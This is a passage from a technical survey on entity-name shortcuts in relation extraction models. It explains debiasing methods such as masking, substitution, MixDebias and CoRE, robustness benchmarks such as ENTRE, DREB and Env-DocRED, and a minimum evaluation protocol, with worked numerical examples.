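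Peng and colleagues used the same masking rate with a different kind of pair. Their matching sentences share a relation in Wikidata but can mention different entities. For example, a sentence about Elon Musk founding SpaceX matches one about Bill Gates as co-founder of Microsoft. For a sentence with vector *x*_A, a matching sentence *x*_B and *N* sentences *x*_i with other relations, the loss is

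*L*_CP = −log [ exp(*x*_A·*x*_B) / (exp(*x*_A·*x*_B) + Σ exp(*x*_A·*x*_i)) ].

If the dot product is 2 for the matching sentence and 1 and 0 for two other sentences, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by making the matching vectors more similar and the others less similar. The total loss also includes BERT's ordinary word-prediction loss, which keeps the model from losing its general knowledge of language.

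Name matching is less of a danger with these pairs, but a model could still memorise that SpaceX and Musk belong with "founded by", and the blanks make this harder. These pairs are noisy too, because a sentence about Musk answering questions at a SpaceX press conference would also count as "founded by". Peng and colleagues accept the noise because this stage is meant to provide a better starting point for training, not a finished relation extractor. They compared only two masking rates, 0.3 and 0.7, and used TACRED scores to choose their settings, so there is no reason to think 0.7 is the best rate for other data.

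Both methods mask names at random, but only in pre-training. The names are visible again in fine-tuning, so the model can still learn from TACRED that Seattle goes with "city of birth". The pre-training may make the model better at using context, but it doesn't remove the shortcut from the labelled data. Type dropout randomly hides type labels, rather than names, during fine-tuning.

### Same-type substitution

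Entity substitution replaces each name with another real name of the same type. The model might receive "Maria was born in Chicago and left Chicago at 18", with the label "city of birth" unchanged. The input looks like ordinary text and contains no new tokens, so it doesn't create a mismatch with the unmasked text the model processes later.

Replacing names at random is meant to break the association between a name and a label. TACRED has 520 training sentences about birth, death or residence in a city, and 12.5% of them are about births. If a program replaced the city at random in all 520, every city would on average appear with the label "city of birth" in 12.5% of its sentences, so no city name would predict that label better than another. If the training set also keeps the original sentences, the association becomes weaker but does not disappear.

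He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, use substitution in a method called MixDebias. They collect the entities in the training set into a dictionary sorted by type and draw replacements from it during training, so the same sentence can appear with different entities each time. They avoid outside sources such as Wikidata, which could introduce a new bias through unfamiliar vocabulary. They also don't replace each name with its type, because names help prevent ambiguity, especially in sentences with several entities of the same type. In "Bill told Ann that Carl had moved to Seattle", Bill, Ann and Carl would all become "person".

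Substitution assumes that the correct label doesn't depend on the names. This assumption fails for the label "alternate names". Replacing "Ruben" with "Peter" and "Ruben van Assouw" with "Thomas Klein" removes the shared name, which was evidence for the label. The program also has to change every mention of an entity. If it replaces only the first "Seattle" with "Chicago", it can produce "Maria was born in Chicago and left Seattle at 18". The label is still correct, but the sentence now describes different events and contains the old name.

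### Consistency loss

If a model trains on the original sentence and its altered copy separately, it learns that both have the same label. A consistency loss adds a direct penalty for treating the two differently. MixDebias measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the labels *k*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*_k log(*P*_k / *Q*_k).

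The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as *Q* gives less probability to labels that *P* considers likely. Suppose there are only two labels, "city of birth" and "no relation". The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the sentence about Seattle, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the copy about Chicago. With natural logarithms,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226,

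*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311.

The two directions give different values, so He and colleagues take the average, here 0.269. If the model's prediction for Chicago were 0.85 and 0.15, the average would be only 0.012.

Consistency is no guarantee of accuracy. A model that gives "no relation" a probability of 0.9 for both sentences has a consistency loss of zero, and both answers are wrong. MixDebias therefore combines this penalty with a loss for the correct label, which gives less weight to examples that the model seems to solve from the entities. For each training sentence, the model makes one prediction from the full input and another from the context without the entities. If *P* and *P*_context are the two probabilities for the correct label, the estimated bias is

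*P*_bias = *P* − λ*P*_context,

and the loss is

*L*_label = −(1 − *P*_bias) log *P*.

He and colleagues tried values of λ between −0.6 and 0.6, and 0.2 worked best. For example, with λ at 0.2, a model might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of two sentences when it uses the full input. If the context alone gives a probability of 0.8 for the first sentence, *P*_bias is 0.74 and the weight (1 − *P*_bias) is 0.26. If the context alone gives only 0.1 for the second, the entities seem to have provided the answer. *P*_bias is then 0.88 and the weight is 0.12, so the second sentence has less than half as much influence on training as the first.

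The complete loss is

*L* = *L*_label + (β/2) [ *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) ],

where *P* and *Q* in the brackets are the full distributions for the original and the altered sentence. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the consistency penalty. With β = 1, the first of the two weighted sentences has a label loss of only 0.03 (0.26 × 0.105), while the Seattle and Chicago predictions add a consistency loss of 0.27. The numbers are invented, but the consistency penalty was also the more effective part in He and colleagues' own experiments.

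The reweighting relies on the model's answers to partial input, which can be misleading if the model wasn't trained on such input. A low *P*_context also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. For "alternate names", the method may give less weight to examples in which the model was right to use the names.

### Partial hiding

A name can also stay in the text while the model receives a blurred version of it. A language model represents each input token by an embedding, a list of numbers. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, alter the embeddings of entity tokens but leave written input such as "@ Bill @ was born in # Seattle # and left Seattle at 18" unchanged.

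For each entity embedding *x*, two single-layer networks calculate a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The method then draws a noisy version

*z* = μ + εσ,

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It blends this version with the original:

*x*′ = (1 − β)*x* + β*z*.

The embeddings of all other tokens stay the same. The β in this formula sets the share of the noisy version and is unrelated to the β in MixDebias. Mensah and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and got the best results with 0.5. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that, for one number in the embedding of "Seattle", *x* is 0.8, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4. If ε is 0.5, *z* is 0.4 and the model receives 0.6. If ε is −1 on the next draw, *z* is −0.2 and the model receives 0.3.

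Without further pressure, the networks could learn to make σ tiny and copy the name into μ. A KL penalty discourages this by pulling the distribution of *z* towards the standard normal. For a single number, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

which is 0.52 in the example. It falls to zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, because *z* is then the same random noise for every name and carries no information about Seattle. The total loss is

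*L* = *L*_CE + α*L*_VIB,

where *L*_CE is the ordinary classification loss, *L*_VIB is the KL penalty and α is a weight calculated from the ratio of the two. The model can keep information about a name in *z* if it reduces the classification loss by enough to justify the penalty.

This trade-off is a weakness when the training data contain a strong shortcut, because a shortcut helps to predict the training labels and so may be among the information most worth keeping. The penalty would discourage the model from storing details of a name that rarely help, but if "Seattle" nearly always goes with "city of birth", the gain in prediction from storing that fact still outweighs the penalty. Also, with β at 0.5, half of the original embedding always remains, so the model may still recognise the name despite the noise.

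Mensah and colleagues interpret low variance σ² as reliance on the entity and high variance as greater use of context. This interpretation is uncertain because the variance measures only how precisely *z* encodes the name. The later layers may not use a precise encoding, or may use the unaltered half of the embedding.

An earlier method from 2023, which Mensah and colleagues call a structured causal model, obscures a name without adding random noise. It finds entities with similar embeddings and replaces the original embedding with the centre of the region around them. "Seattle" might become a point between Portland, Tacoma and other similar names, which would preserve much of what they have in common, such as being cities. Both this method and the variational one require access to the model's embeddings. Mensah and colleagues tested their method on LUKE and RoBERTa, and acknowledge that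 it doesn't easily extend to large language models.

### Subtraction at test time

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, object to masking because it removes the meaning of names along with the shortcut. Their alternative, CoRE, leaves training unchanged, so the model still learns whatever associations the data contain. It is meant to remove the influence of those associations from each prediction afterwards.

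It does this by asking what the model would predict without the text. For the example sentence, the model receives the normal input, then a version with only the two entities visible ("Bill \_ \_ \_ Seattle \_ \_ \_ \_ \_"), and finally an input with everything hidden. Each produces a list of scores, one for each relation. CoRE combines them as

*Y*_final = *Y*_full − λ₁*Y*_entities − λ₂*Y*_empty.

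The second term removes the prediction based on the entities alone. The third removes the model's general bias toward some labels, such as those that are frequent in the training data. Where entity types are available, CoRE also uses them to rule out impossible relations.

"Bill flew to Seattle on Monday" shows how this can correct an error. Suppose that λ₁ is 0.5, λ₂ is 0.2 and the model gives these scores:

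| Input | City of birth | No relation |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Entities only | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Empty | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| After subtraction | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The correction changes the prediction from "city of birth" to "no relation". If "Bill was born in Seattle" scores 4.0 for "city of birth" and 0.5 for "no relation", subtracting the same amounts (1.0 and 0.4) leaves 3.0 and 0.1, so the correct answer still scores higher. The size of the correction depends on the entities and hardly at all on what the sentence says about them.

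In one TACRED example, a woman named Bibi refused demands that she convert to Islam. The model predicted the relation "religion" between Bibi and Islam, and made the same prediction from the two names alone. After the subtraction, it correctly predicted "no relation". In another example, Alan Gross was in a Cuban military hospital, and the subtraction corrected his predicted relation to Cuba from "origin" to "countries of residence".

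Wang and colleagues choose λ₁ and λ₂ by searching values between −2 and 2 for the best score on validation data, and use the same values for every test example. Negative values would add to the entities' influence instead of removing it. If the validation data contain the same shortcuts as the training data, the best-scoring λ₁ may leave much of the shortcut in place. The search would be more reliable with validation data that contain unfamiliar or misleading names.

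CoRE's mismatch is the opposite of full masking's, because the model trains on full sentences and then receives input with the context hidden. The entity-only prediction may therefore reflect more than the influence of the entities, although Wang and colleagues say it reflects only that. Subtracting this prediction can also remove legitimate evidence, as the reweighting in MixDebias can. According to He and colleagues, a correction after training may not fully remove what the model has learned. CoRE's practical advantage is that it works on an existing model without retraining, if the model's scores are available.

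### The methods compared

Every method in the table needs the locations of the two entities at test time, because the input has to specify which pair the question is about. The last column lists what else each method needs.

| Method | What it hides | What it keeps | Main costs | Further needs at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain placeholder | Names and types | Context and roles | Loses type evidence and clues in names | The same masking |
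| Typed placeholder | Names | Context, roles and types | Loses clues in names; type shortcuts remain | The same masking and a source of types |
| Numbered placeholder | Every mention of a name | Links between mentions; types if included | Loses clues in names; coreference errors | The same masking and a coreference system |
| Random masking in pre-training | About 70% of the marked names | All names in fine-tuning | Large extra training run; shortcuts can return in fine-tuning | None |
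| Same-type substitution | The original names in altered copies | Types and natural text | Wrong labels where names matter | None |
| MixDebias | As for substitution, plus a consistency penalty | The original sentence alongside its copy | About three predictions for each training sentence; two settings to tune | None |
| Variational compression | Part of each entity's embedding | Text, context and the rest of the embedding | Extra layers; the name may remain recognisable | Access to embeddings and the added layers |
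| CoRE | Nothing in training; subtracts the entities' influence later | The full input | Extra prediction for each pair; may subtract legitimate evidence | The model's scores and tuned values of λ₁ and λ₂ |

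## Tests that show whether reliance has fallen

A model that has learned to associate Seattle with "city of birth" can do well on TACRED's ordinary test set, because most of its examples contain a name from the training set. To find out whether a training method has weakened such associations, researchers need test examples in which the names don't help. They can delete the examples with familiar names, or keep the sentences and replace the names.

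### Deleting examples with familiar names

Zhou and Chen removed the roughly 70% of TACRED's test examples that contain an entity from the training set. They did the same for Re-TACRED, which left 3,815 of 13,418 examples. The remaining sentences are real and keep their original labels, so this test avoids the odd sentences and wrong labels that replacing names can produce.

Unmasked models did not score lower on the filtered TACRED test. Zhou and Chen's best model, a version of RoBERTa that receives both names and types, scored 74.6 on the full test and 78.7 on the filtered one. This does not show that unfamiliar names are easier, because the filter also changes the mix of labels. Zhou and Chen warn that the two scores are not directly comparable. The filter probably removes a much larger share of some relations' examples than of others'. TACRED's objects include job titles and countries,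 and a common title like "president" is likely to occur in the training set, while the name of someone's child usually won't.

Two models can be compared fairly on the same filtered examples, and the result shows which performs better on names absent from its fine-tuning data. It does not show how much either model relies on familiar names. A model may have learned to associate Seattle with "city of birth", for example, but the filter removes every example with Seattle as an entity, so this shortcut cannot affect the score. The remaining names may also be familiar from pre-training.

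The 2022 evaluation of CoRE used a stricter filter, keeping only examples whose relation a model could not predict from the names alone. A study by He and colleagues found that this filter greatly reduced the share of "no relation" examples. With fewer of these examples, a model has fewer chances to predict a relation where none exists, so it can raise its score just by predicting relations more often.

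### ENTRE: searching for names that cause errors

Replacing names keeps sentences that a filter would delete. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) argue that TACRED needs name replacement because its range of names is narrow. Its 15,509 test examples have only 420 different subjects, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 of them. They also found that more than 10% of the test examples have a wrongly marked entity, such as Bank of America labelled as a person. Removing faulty examples left 12,419.

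Their method, ENTRE, replaces the names of people and organisations with others of the same type. The new names come from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the model on the test examples and collect those it gets right.
2. Replace the names in these examples with random names of the same type.
3. Run the model on the changed examples, collect those it still gets right, and replace their names again. Repeat this up to 200 times.

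The test takes each example the model initially gets right and tries new names in it one at a time. "Bill was born in Seattle" might become a sentence about Liu Shaozhuo, then one about Mao Weiming. If the model gets the sentence wrong, the test stops changing it and keeps the name that caused the error. The test doesn't change examples the model got wrong at the start, so new names can lower the score but can't raise it.

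The loop therefore searches for names that fool the model under test, which is much harsher than giving it random new names. Suppose that a model labels a sentence correctly with a share *p* of all possible names. If the draws are independent, the probability that it is still correct after *k* replacements is *p*ᵏ:

| Share of names with a correct answer | After 1 replacement | After 10 | After 50 | After 200 |
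|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 34.9% | 0.5% | about 0% |

If a model is right with 99 names out of 100, a single random replacement would cause an error on only about 1% of such sentences, but 200 replacements would cause at least one error on about 87% of them.

Unmasked models scored much lower on ENTRED, the altered test set that Wang and colleagues released, than on TACRED. LUKE, a language model with special pre-training on entities, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, and Zhou and Chen's RoBERTa model fell from 74.6 to 49.3. The ENTRE paper's table gives LUKE's loss as 44%, but a fall of 27.7 points from 72.7 is 38%.

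Neither percentage estimates how often LUKE would fail on ordinary text with new names. It is also unclear which model's predictions guided the search when Wang and colleagues built ENTRED. If they used LUKE, the drop in the RoBERTa model's score shows that names chosen to make one model fail can also make another fail. LUKE's 45.0 would then be less bad than it looks, because a model that failed on every sentence with just one name in a hundred would have scored far lower under such a search.

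Some of the altered sentences are strange. In a sentence about a loan agreement, two unrelated organisations became "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", and LUKE predicted the relation "members". A single random draw would rarely produce such a misleading pair. In another sentence, a mother mourns her murdered daughter, renamed Matti Koistinen although Matti is a Finnish man's name, and LUKE missed the relation "children". Replacing names can also make the label "alternate names" wrong, and Wang and colleagues describe no exception for it. These wrong labels could lower a model's recall by up to about seven points.

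ENTRE also leaves place names unchanged. In "Liu Shaozhuo was born in Seattle", a model can still infer "city of birth" from the word "Seattle", so the test would miss the shortcut used as the main example here.

This loop can't cause errors in a model that never sees names, because replacing the names leaves the placeholders unchanged. A stable score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the context. LUKE with both names and types hidden scored 21.3 before replacement and 21.0 after.

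### DREB: choosing names with little bias

He et al. built DREB to break the link between names and relations while keeping the altered sentences natural. They replaced names with others of the same type from Wikidata, using two other models to choose among the candidates.

One test uses a bias evaluator, a neural network trained to predict the relation from the entity pair alone. For "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage", it receives only "Steve Jobs" and "Apple". To keep a model from getting the answer from the names alone, He and colleagues look for replacement pairs from which the evaluator cannot easily predict the correct label.

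The other is GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which they use to check that the new sentences read naturally. For a sentence *W* of *n* words, they calculate the perplexity from

log PPL(*W*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁),

where each probability is the one GPT-2 gives to a word after seeing the words before it. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 4.6. If the last word is a less expected name with a probability of 0.001, it rises to 21.5. He and colleagues generate several versions of each sentence and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. Their plots of sentence vectors show the altered sentences largely overlapping with the originals, while sentences made without this check had drifted away. DREB also keeps the original proportions of the labels, unlike the filtered tests.

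They applied the procedure to all three versions of TACRED, with these results for unmasked models:

| Dataset | LUKE, original test | LUKE, DREB | Zhou and Chen's model, original test | Zhou and Chen's model, DREB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 70.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| TACREV | 80.2 | 50.6 | 79.4 | 57.2 |
| Re-TACRED | 88.9 | 39.4 | 87.4 | 46.3 |

LUKE loses 26.4 points on TACRED, close to its loss on ENTRED. DREB's names were not chosen to fool LUKE itself, so the large drop is better evidence that LUKE relied on names. But DREB is probably harder than a test with randomly drawn names. The bias evaluator was trained on the same pairs as LUKE and may have learned the same associations. If "little bias" means a low probability for the correct label, a pair that strongly suggests a wrong label would pass as easily as a neutral one. The perplexity check may make DREB easier by favouring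 well-known names, which appear more often in GPT-2's training data.

The largest drops are on Re-TACRED, the version of TACRED with the most careful labels. This is surprising if, as Zhou and Chen suspect, some of the original annotators labelled sentences from the entities alone, because correcting those labels should have made the shortcut less useful. He et al. do not explain the result.

#### The combined measure

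A debiasing method can improve the score on altered names and lower it on ordinary text. To combine the two effects, He and colleagues define bias mitigation efficiency (BME):

BME = α · (new F1 on original test / old F1 on original test) + (1 − α) · (new F1 on DREB / old F1 on DREB).

"Old" refers to the baseline model and "new" to the same model after debiasing. With α set to 0.5, BME is the plain average of the two ratios. A value above 1 is supposed to mean an overall improvement.

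The ratios give a point of F1 more weight on DREB than on TACRED, because LUKE starts at 44.4 on DREB and 70.8 on TACRED. A gain of one point on DREB therefore offsets a loss of 1.6 points on TACRED. On Re-TACRED, it offsets a loss of 2.3 points. Debiased focal loss, one of the debiasing methods that He and colleagues tested on LUKE, lowered the average of the TACRED and DREB scores from 57.6 to 56.8 but still had a BME of 1.01.

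With a weaker baseline, BME can exceed 1, which indicates improvement, even when the new model does poorly on both tests. Suppose a baseline scores 70 on the original test and 20 on the altered one, and a new model scores 40 and 30. The ratios are 0.57 and 1.50, so BME is 1.04, even though the new model has lost 30 points on ordinary text and is still wrong most of the time when the names change. The two separate F1 scores are more informative than BME.

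### Env-DocRED: renaming through whole documents

In a longer text, the same entity may appear several times under different names, and all of them have to change together. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, developed a method for this and applied it to DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia passages with 96 relations and an average of 19.5 entities per document. They also applied it to Re-DocRED, which adds many relations that DocRED's annotators had missed. The method has four steps:

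1. Link each entity to its entry in Wikidata.
2. Look up its specific type. The type of Westlife, for example, is "boy band".
3. Find other entries of this type with at least as many alternative names as the document uses for the entity.
4. Pick one at random and replace each name separately. "Sony Music" might become "Matador Records", and "Sony" then becomes "Matador".

The specific types matter because DocRED has relations such as "record label", and replacing a record label with an airline would make the annotation wrong. Numbers and dates are not in Wikidata, so Meng and colleagues changed those by rule. They made five versions of each test document and renamed more than 92% of entities, but did not search for names that fool a model.

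All six trained models lost between 21% and 31% of their F1. The best model's score fell from 79.3 on Re-DocRED to 57.0 on the renamed version. GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted with three worked examples instead of being trained on the dataset, fell from 32.4 to 23.1. As with TACRED, the relative drops were larger on the better-annotated version of the dataset.

Most of the loss was in recall. One BERT-based model found 65.5% of the relations in the original documents but only 37.3% in the renamed ones, while its precision fell from 84.6% to 81.5%. With unfamiliar names, it mostly missed relations rather than reporting false ones. The relative drop was about twice as large for relations between entities that never appear in the same sentence, where the model must connect information across sentences.

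Meng and colleagues also report a score that excludes facts that appear in both the training and test documents. For the best model on Re-DocRED, this score was 78.6, which is 0.7 points below the ordinary one, while renaming entities lowered the model's score by 22.3 points. Removing repeated facts, a mild version of Zhou and Chen's filter, therefore showed almost none of the model's dependence on names.

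But shortcuts learned in training explain only part of the drop. Renaming reduced the share of entity mentions that occur in the training set from 27.3% to 6.9%, and it also made the entities more obscure. Their median number of relations in Wikidata, a measure of popularity, fell from 81 to 13. A model may have learned in pre-training that Sony Music is a record label but not that Matador is one, and such knowledge is legitimate evidence for many relations. Choosing replacements as well known as the originals would help to separate the two causes.

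### Changing names to test large language models

Researchers often test large language models using only a prompt, so the concern is less about names memorised in fine-tuning than about entities the model knows from pre-training. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of each text with invented names, after checking that the names did not exist. They also changed numbers and dates, under rules that keep the text consistent. If an article reports nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up.

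All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers depend on the replaced details, their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over all questions, almost doubling its error rate. When a model got one of these reasoning questions wrong on a fictitious text, it gave the real article's answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so familiar names seem to help these models in some way other than by letting them recall the answer.

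Tighidet and colleagues warn that a small drop in accuracy can also mean that a model does poorly on both versions. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.4 points, less than Claude, but its accuracy on the original texts was only 78.3%. They therefore rank models by accuracy on the fictitious texts and report the drop separately.

Some models were also tested with only some of the entities replaced. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities approached 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A partly altered text contains false statements about real entities, which may conflict with what the model learned in training. Such conflicts may also cause some of the drops on the older tests. ENTRE puts new people's names into sentences with real places, and Env-DocRED picks each replacement independently, so a real city can end up in the wrong country.

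*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand insincere politeness in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. The researchers renamed the characters consistently in 508 multiple-choice questions, without changing the dialogue or the characters' roles. Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell only from 36.2% to 32.5%, but its original score was not far above guessing. After training on an expert's interpretations of lines from the same series, Qwen3-8B scored 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with new ones, so its score was then stable at a reasonable level of accuracy.

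*STAGE* (2026), a larger test on film scripts, found much smaller effects from changing names. It compares original and pseudonymised versions of 151 screenplays, with 5,010 questions. When models had to answer without the script, all four estimated effects were negative, but their confidence intervals included zero. The effects were also weak and uncertain when models could retrieve passages from the script. One possible reason for the difference is that Kang and colleagues used a single, very popular series that viewers have discussed at length online.

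*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) comes closer to relation extraction. Efeoglu and Paschke asked five models to choose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated one, such as "child", "father" and "followed by". Replacing the names in sentences from the FewRel dataset lowered the average F1 from 42.5 to 39.6. On a second dataset, TekGen, the drop from 55.2 to 55.0 was not statistically significant. The replacement was unreliable. In a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the program changed the father's name to Devin Rodriguez but left Aage's unchanged. Efeoglu and Paschke did not count the names it missed or check whether the new sentences kept their meaning, and replacing a father's name with a woman's could make the label doubtful.

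Researchers can also measure a model's reliance on names without looking at its accuracy. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences whose correct label doesn't depend on the name in them. One describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, so the correct label is "not credible" for Sweden and Algeria alike. They inserted the names of countries, companies and politicians into thousands of such sentences and collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models.

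For each name and sentence, they calculate a score *s*, the average value of the labels weighted by the model's probabilities, with positive values for favourable labels. They then standardise it:

δ = (*s* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *s* over all names in the same sentence. Averaged over sentences and tasks, Sweden had a score of +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. The names therefore shifted the predictions in a consistent direction. But the standardised score doesn't show how large the shift was. If one model's probability for "not credible" varies between 0.60 and 0.99 and another's only between 0.98 and 0.99, both can produce the same values of δ. To test whether training has reduced reliance, it is better to compare the unstandardised scores, or to count how often a new name changes the predicted label.

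### A minimum protocol

A study that claims to have reduced a model's reliance on names should include at least the following:

1. **An unmasked baseline.** Train the same model on the same data with the names visible, and run it through every test. Scores from other papers are a poor substitute. LUKE's score on the ordinary TACRED test was 72.7 in the ENTRE study and 70.8 in the DREB study.

2. **An in-distribution test.** Report precision and recall on the ordinary test set as well as F1. This shows what the method costs, and it exposes a model whose predictions are stable only because it rarely asserts a relation.

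3. **Random replacement.** Replace each entity once, under all its names, with another of the same specific type and similar popularity. Include places if the relations involve them, and leave out relations such as "alternate names" that depend on the names themselves. For a masked model, run the tagging program again on the altered text. The placeholders hide the new names from the model, but the program may fail to recognise them.

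4. **Adversarial replacement.** Run a search like ENTRE's separately against each model, with the same list of names and the same limit. Report the score after 1, 10, 50 and 200 replacements, so that readers can distinguish a model that fails with most new names from one that fails with a rare few. For a masked model, the result will be flat by design and shouldn't count as evidence that it reads the context.

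5. **A real new domain.** Test on labelled text from another source, as researchers do in cross-domain fact verification. Here the wording changes along with the names, so a masked model that has learned little from the context can fail too.

6. **Several seeds.** Repeat the training with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples, and repeat the random replacement with different draws. The best model that Meng and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 0.26 points over five training runs on Re-DocRED, but 0.94 on the renamed documents. A one-point gain on altered names from a single run could easily be chance.

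## Results in relation extraction

Studies disagree about whether masking names improves relation extraction, largely because they tested it on different kinds of names. Models given both names and types outscored models given typed placeholders on the original TACRED sentences, and did so by a smaller margin on sentences with unfamiliar names. Masking clearly helped only on sentences with names found by searching for ones that cause errors.

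Nearly all of this evidence comes from BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019) and LUKE (2020), which are encoder models that convert text into vectors for a classifier. They are small and old by today's standards, but in 2025 Mensah and colleagues still described fine-tuned models of this kind as the best at relation extraction, particularly in biomedicine and finance.

### Typed placeholders and typed names

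In 2021 Zhou and Chen compared five ways of presenting the two entities to a model. These are F1 scores on TACRED's ordinary test set, each the median of five training runs:

| What the model receives | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed placeholders | 69.6 | 70.6 | 60.9 |
| Names between new marker tokens, no types | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Names between punctuation marks, no types | 68.7 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
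| Names between new marker tokens that include the type | 71.5 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Names between punctuation marks, types as ordinary words | 70.9 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

BERT did slightly better with typed placeholders than with names without types. This agrees with the 2020 pilot study, in which BERT gained 0.3 points when types replaced names. But a typed placeholder both hides the name and adds the type. When BERT-large received names and types together, it scored 72.9, 2.3 points more than with placeholders, so the name still helped when the model knew the type.

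Those two points could come from memorised associations, because most of TACRED's test examples contain a name from the training set. Zhou and Chen therefore repeated the comparison on the filtered tests, which contain only unfamiliar names:

| Model | TACRED, placeholders | TACRED, names and types | Re-TACRED, placeholders | Re-TACRED, names and types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.2 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
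| BERT-large | 75.8 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 91.7 |

Keeping the names gave the best results every time, and also with all three models on TACREV. Zhou and Chen conclude that what a model learns from names can carry over to entities it has not seen in training. They don't identify what carries over, but it could be the form of a name, such as the word "University" in it, or facts about the entity from pre-training.

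On TACRED, the lead of models that saw entity names over models that saw masks shrank when the names were unfamiliar, from 2.3 points to 1.2 for BERT-large and from 1.9 to 0.6 for BERT-base. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the drop is what one would expect if part of the benefit came from memorised names. The lead was larger on Re-TACRED, which has cleaner labels, at 3.2 points for BERT-base and 4.2 for BERT-large. Cleaner labels should have reduced the lead if names had helped mainly by predicting the mistakes of annotators who skipped the sentence.

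Label errors seem to make entity types look more useful than they are. Adding types to names raised BERT-large's score by 3.2 points on TACRED, but by only 1.5 on the test examples whose labels Re-TACRED left unchanged. For RoBERTa, the gain dropped from 3.9 points to 0.8. Zhou and Chen did not test placeholders on these examples. A placeholder adds only the type, so BERT's small gain from replacing untyped names with placeholders might disappear on these examples.

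### The problem with new tokens

RoBERTa scored 13.7 points lower with placeholders than with names and types, a drop six times as large as BERT-large's. Zhou and Chen link this to the placeholder tokens, which start with random vectors and get their meaning only from fine-tuning.

The other rows of their table partly support this explanation. RoBERTa also did worse when new marker tokens replaced punctuation around the names, by 0.7 points without types and 3.6 with them, while BERT did about equally well with both. However, 3.6 points is far less than 13.7, possibly because the marker tokens leave the name visible, so RoBERTa can use it even if it has learned little about the markers. With a placeholder, the model has only the new token at the entity's position, and the classifier takes its input from there. RoBERTa may also depend more on names than BERT does. A mask made of ordinary words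 would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

This confound affects much of the later evidence. The studies that tested masking on replaced names used RoBERTa and LUKE, which is initialized from RoBERTa's weights. None tested a masked BERT. Some of the losses they attribute to hiding names may come from the placeholder tokens.

### Masking under adversarial replacement

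In the ENTRE study of 2023, Wang and colleagues tested several inputs and methods on TACRED and on ENTRED, its version with names from an adversarial search. These are the F1 scores:

| Model and input | TACRED | ENTRED |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, names and types | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| RoBERTa, typed placeholders | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa, neither names nor types | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| RoBERTa with CoRE | 74.7 | 64.2 |
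| LUKE, names | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE, names and types | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| LUKE, typed placeholders | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| LUKE with CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 |

Masking's best result in this literature is with RoBERTa. With placeholders, the model scored 13.7 points lower than the unmasked model on the original test but 12.0 points higher on the altered test, ENTRED. The masked model's score rose from 60.9 on the original test to 61.3 on ENTRED, probably because the researchers left 3,090 faulty examples out of ENTRED. The new names didn't cause the rise, since the masked model can't see them.

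Masked LUKE's scores are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained LUKE on typed placeholders or only inserted them at test time. They list masking among the methods for improving generalisation, which implies that they used it in training. With the placeholders, LUKE scored 44.9 on the original test, 16 points below masked RoBERTa.

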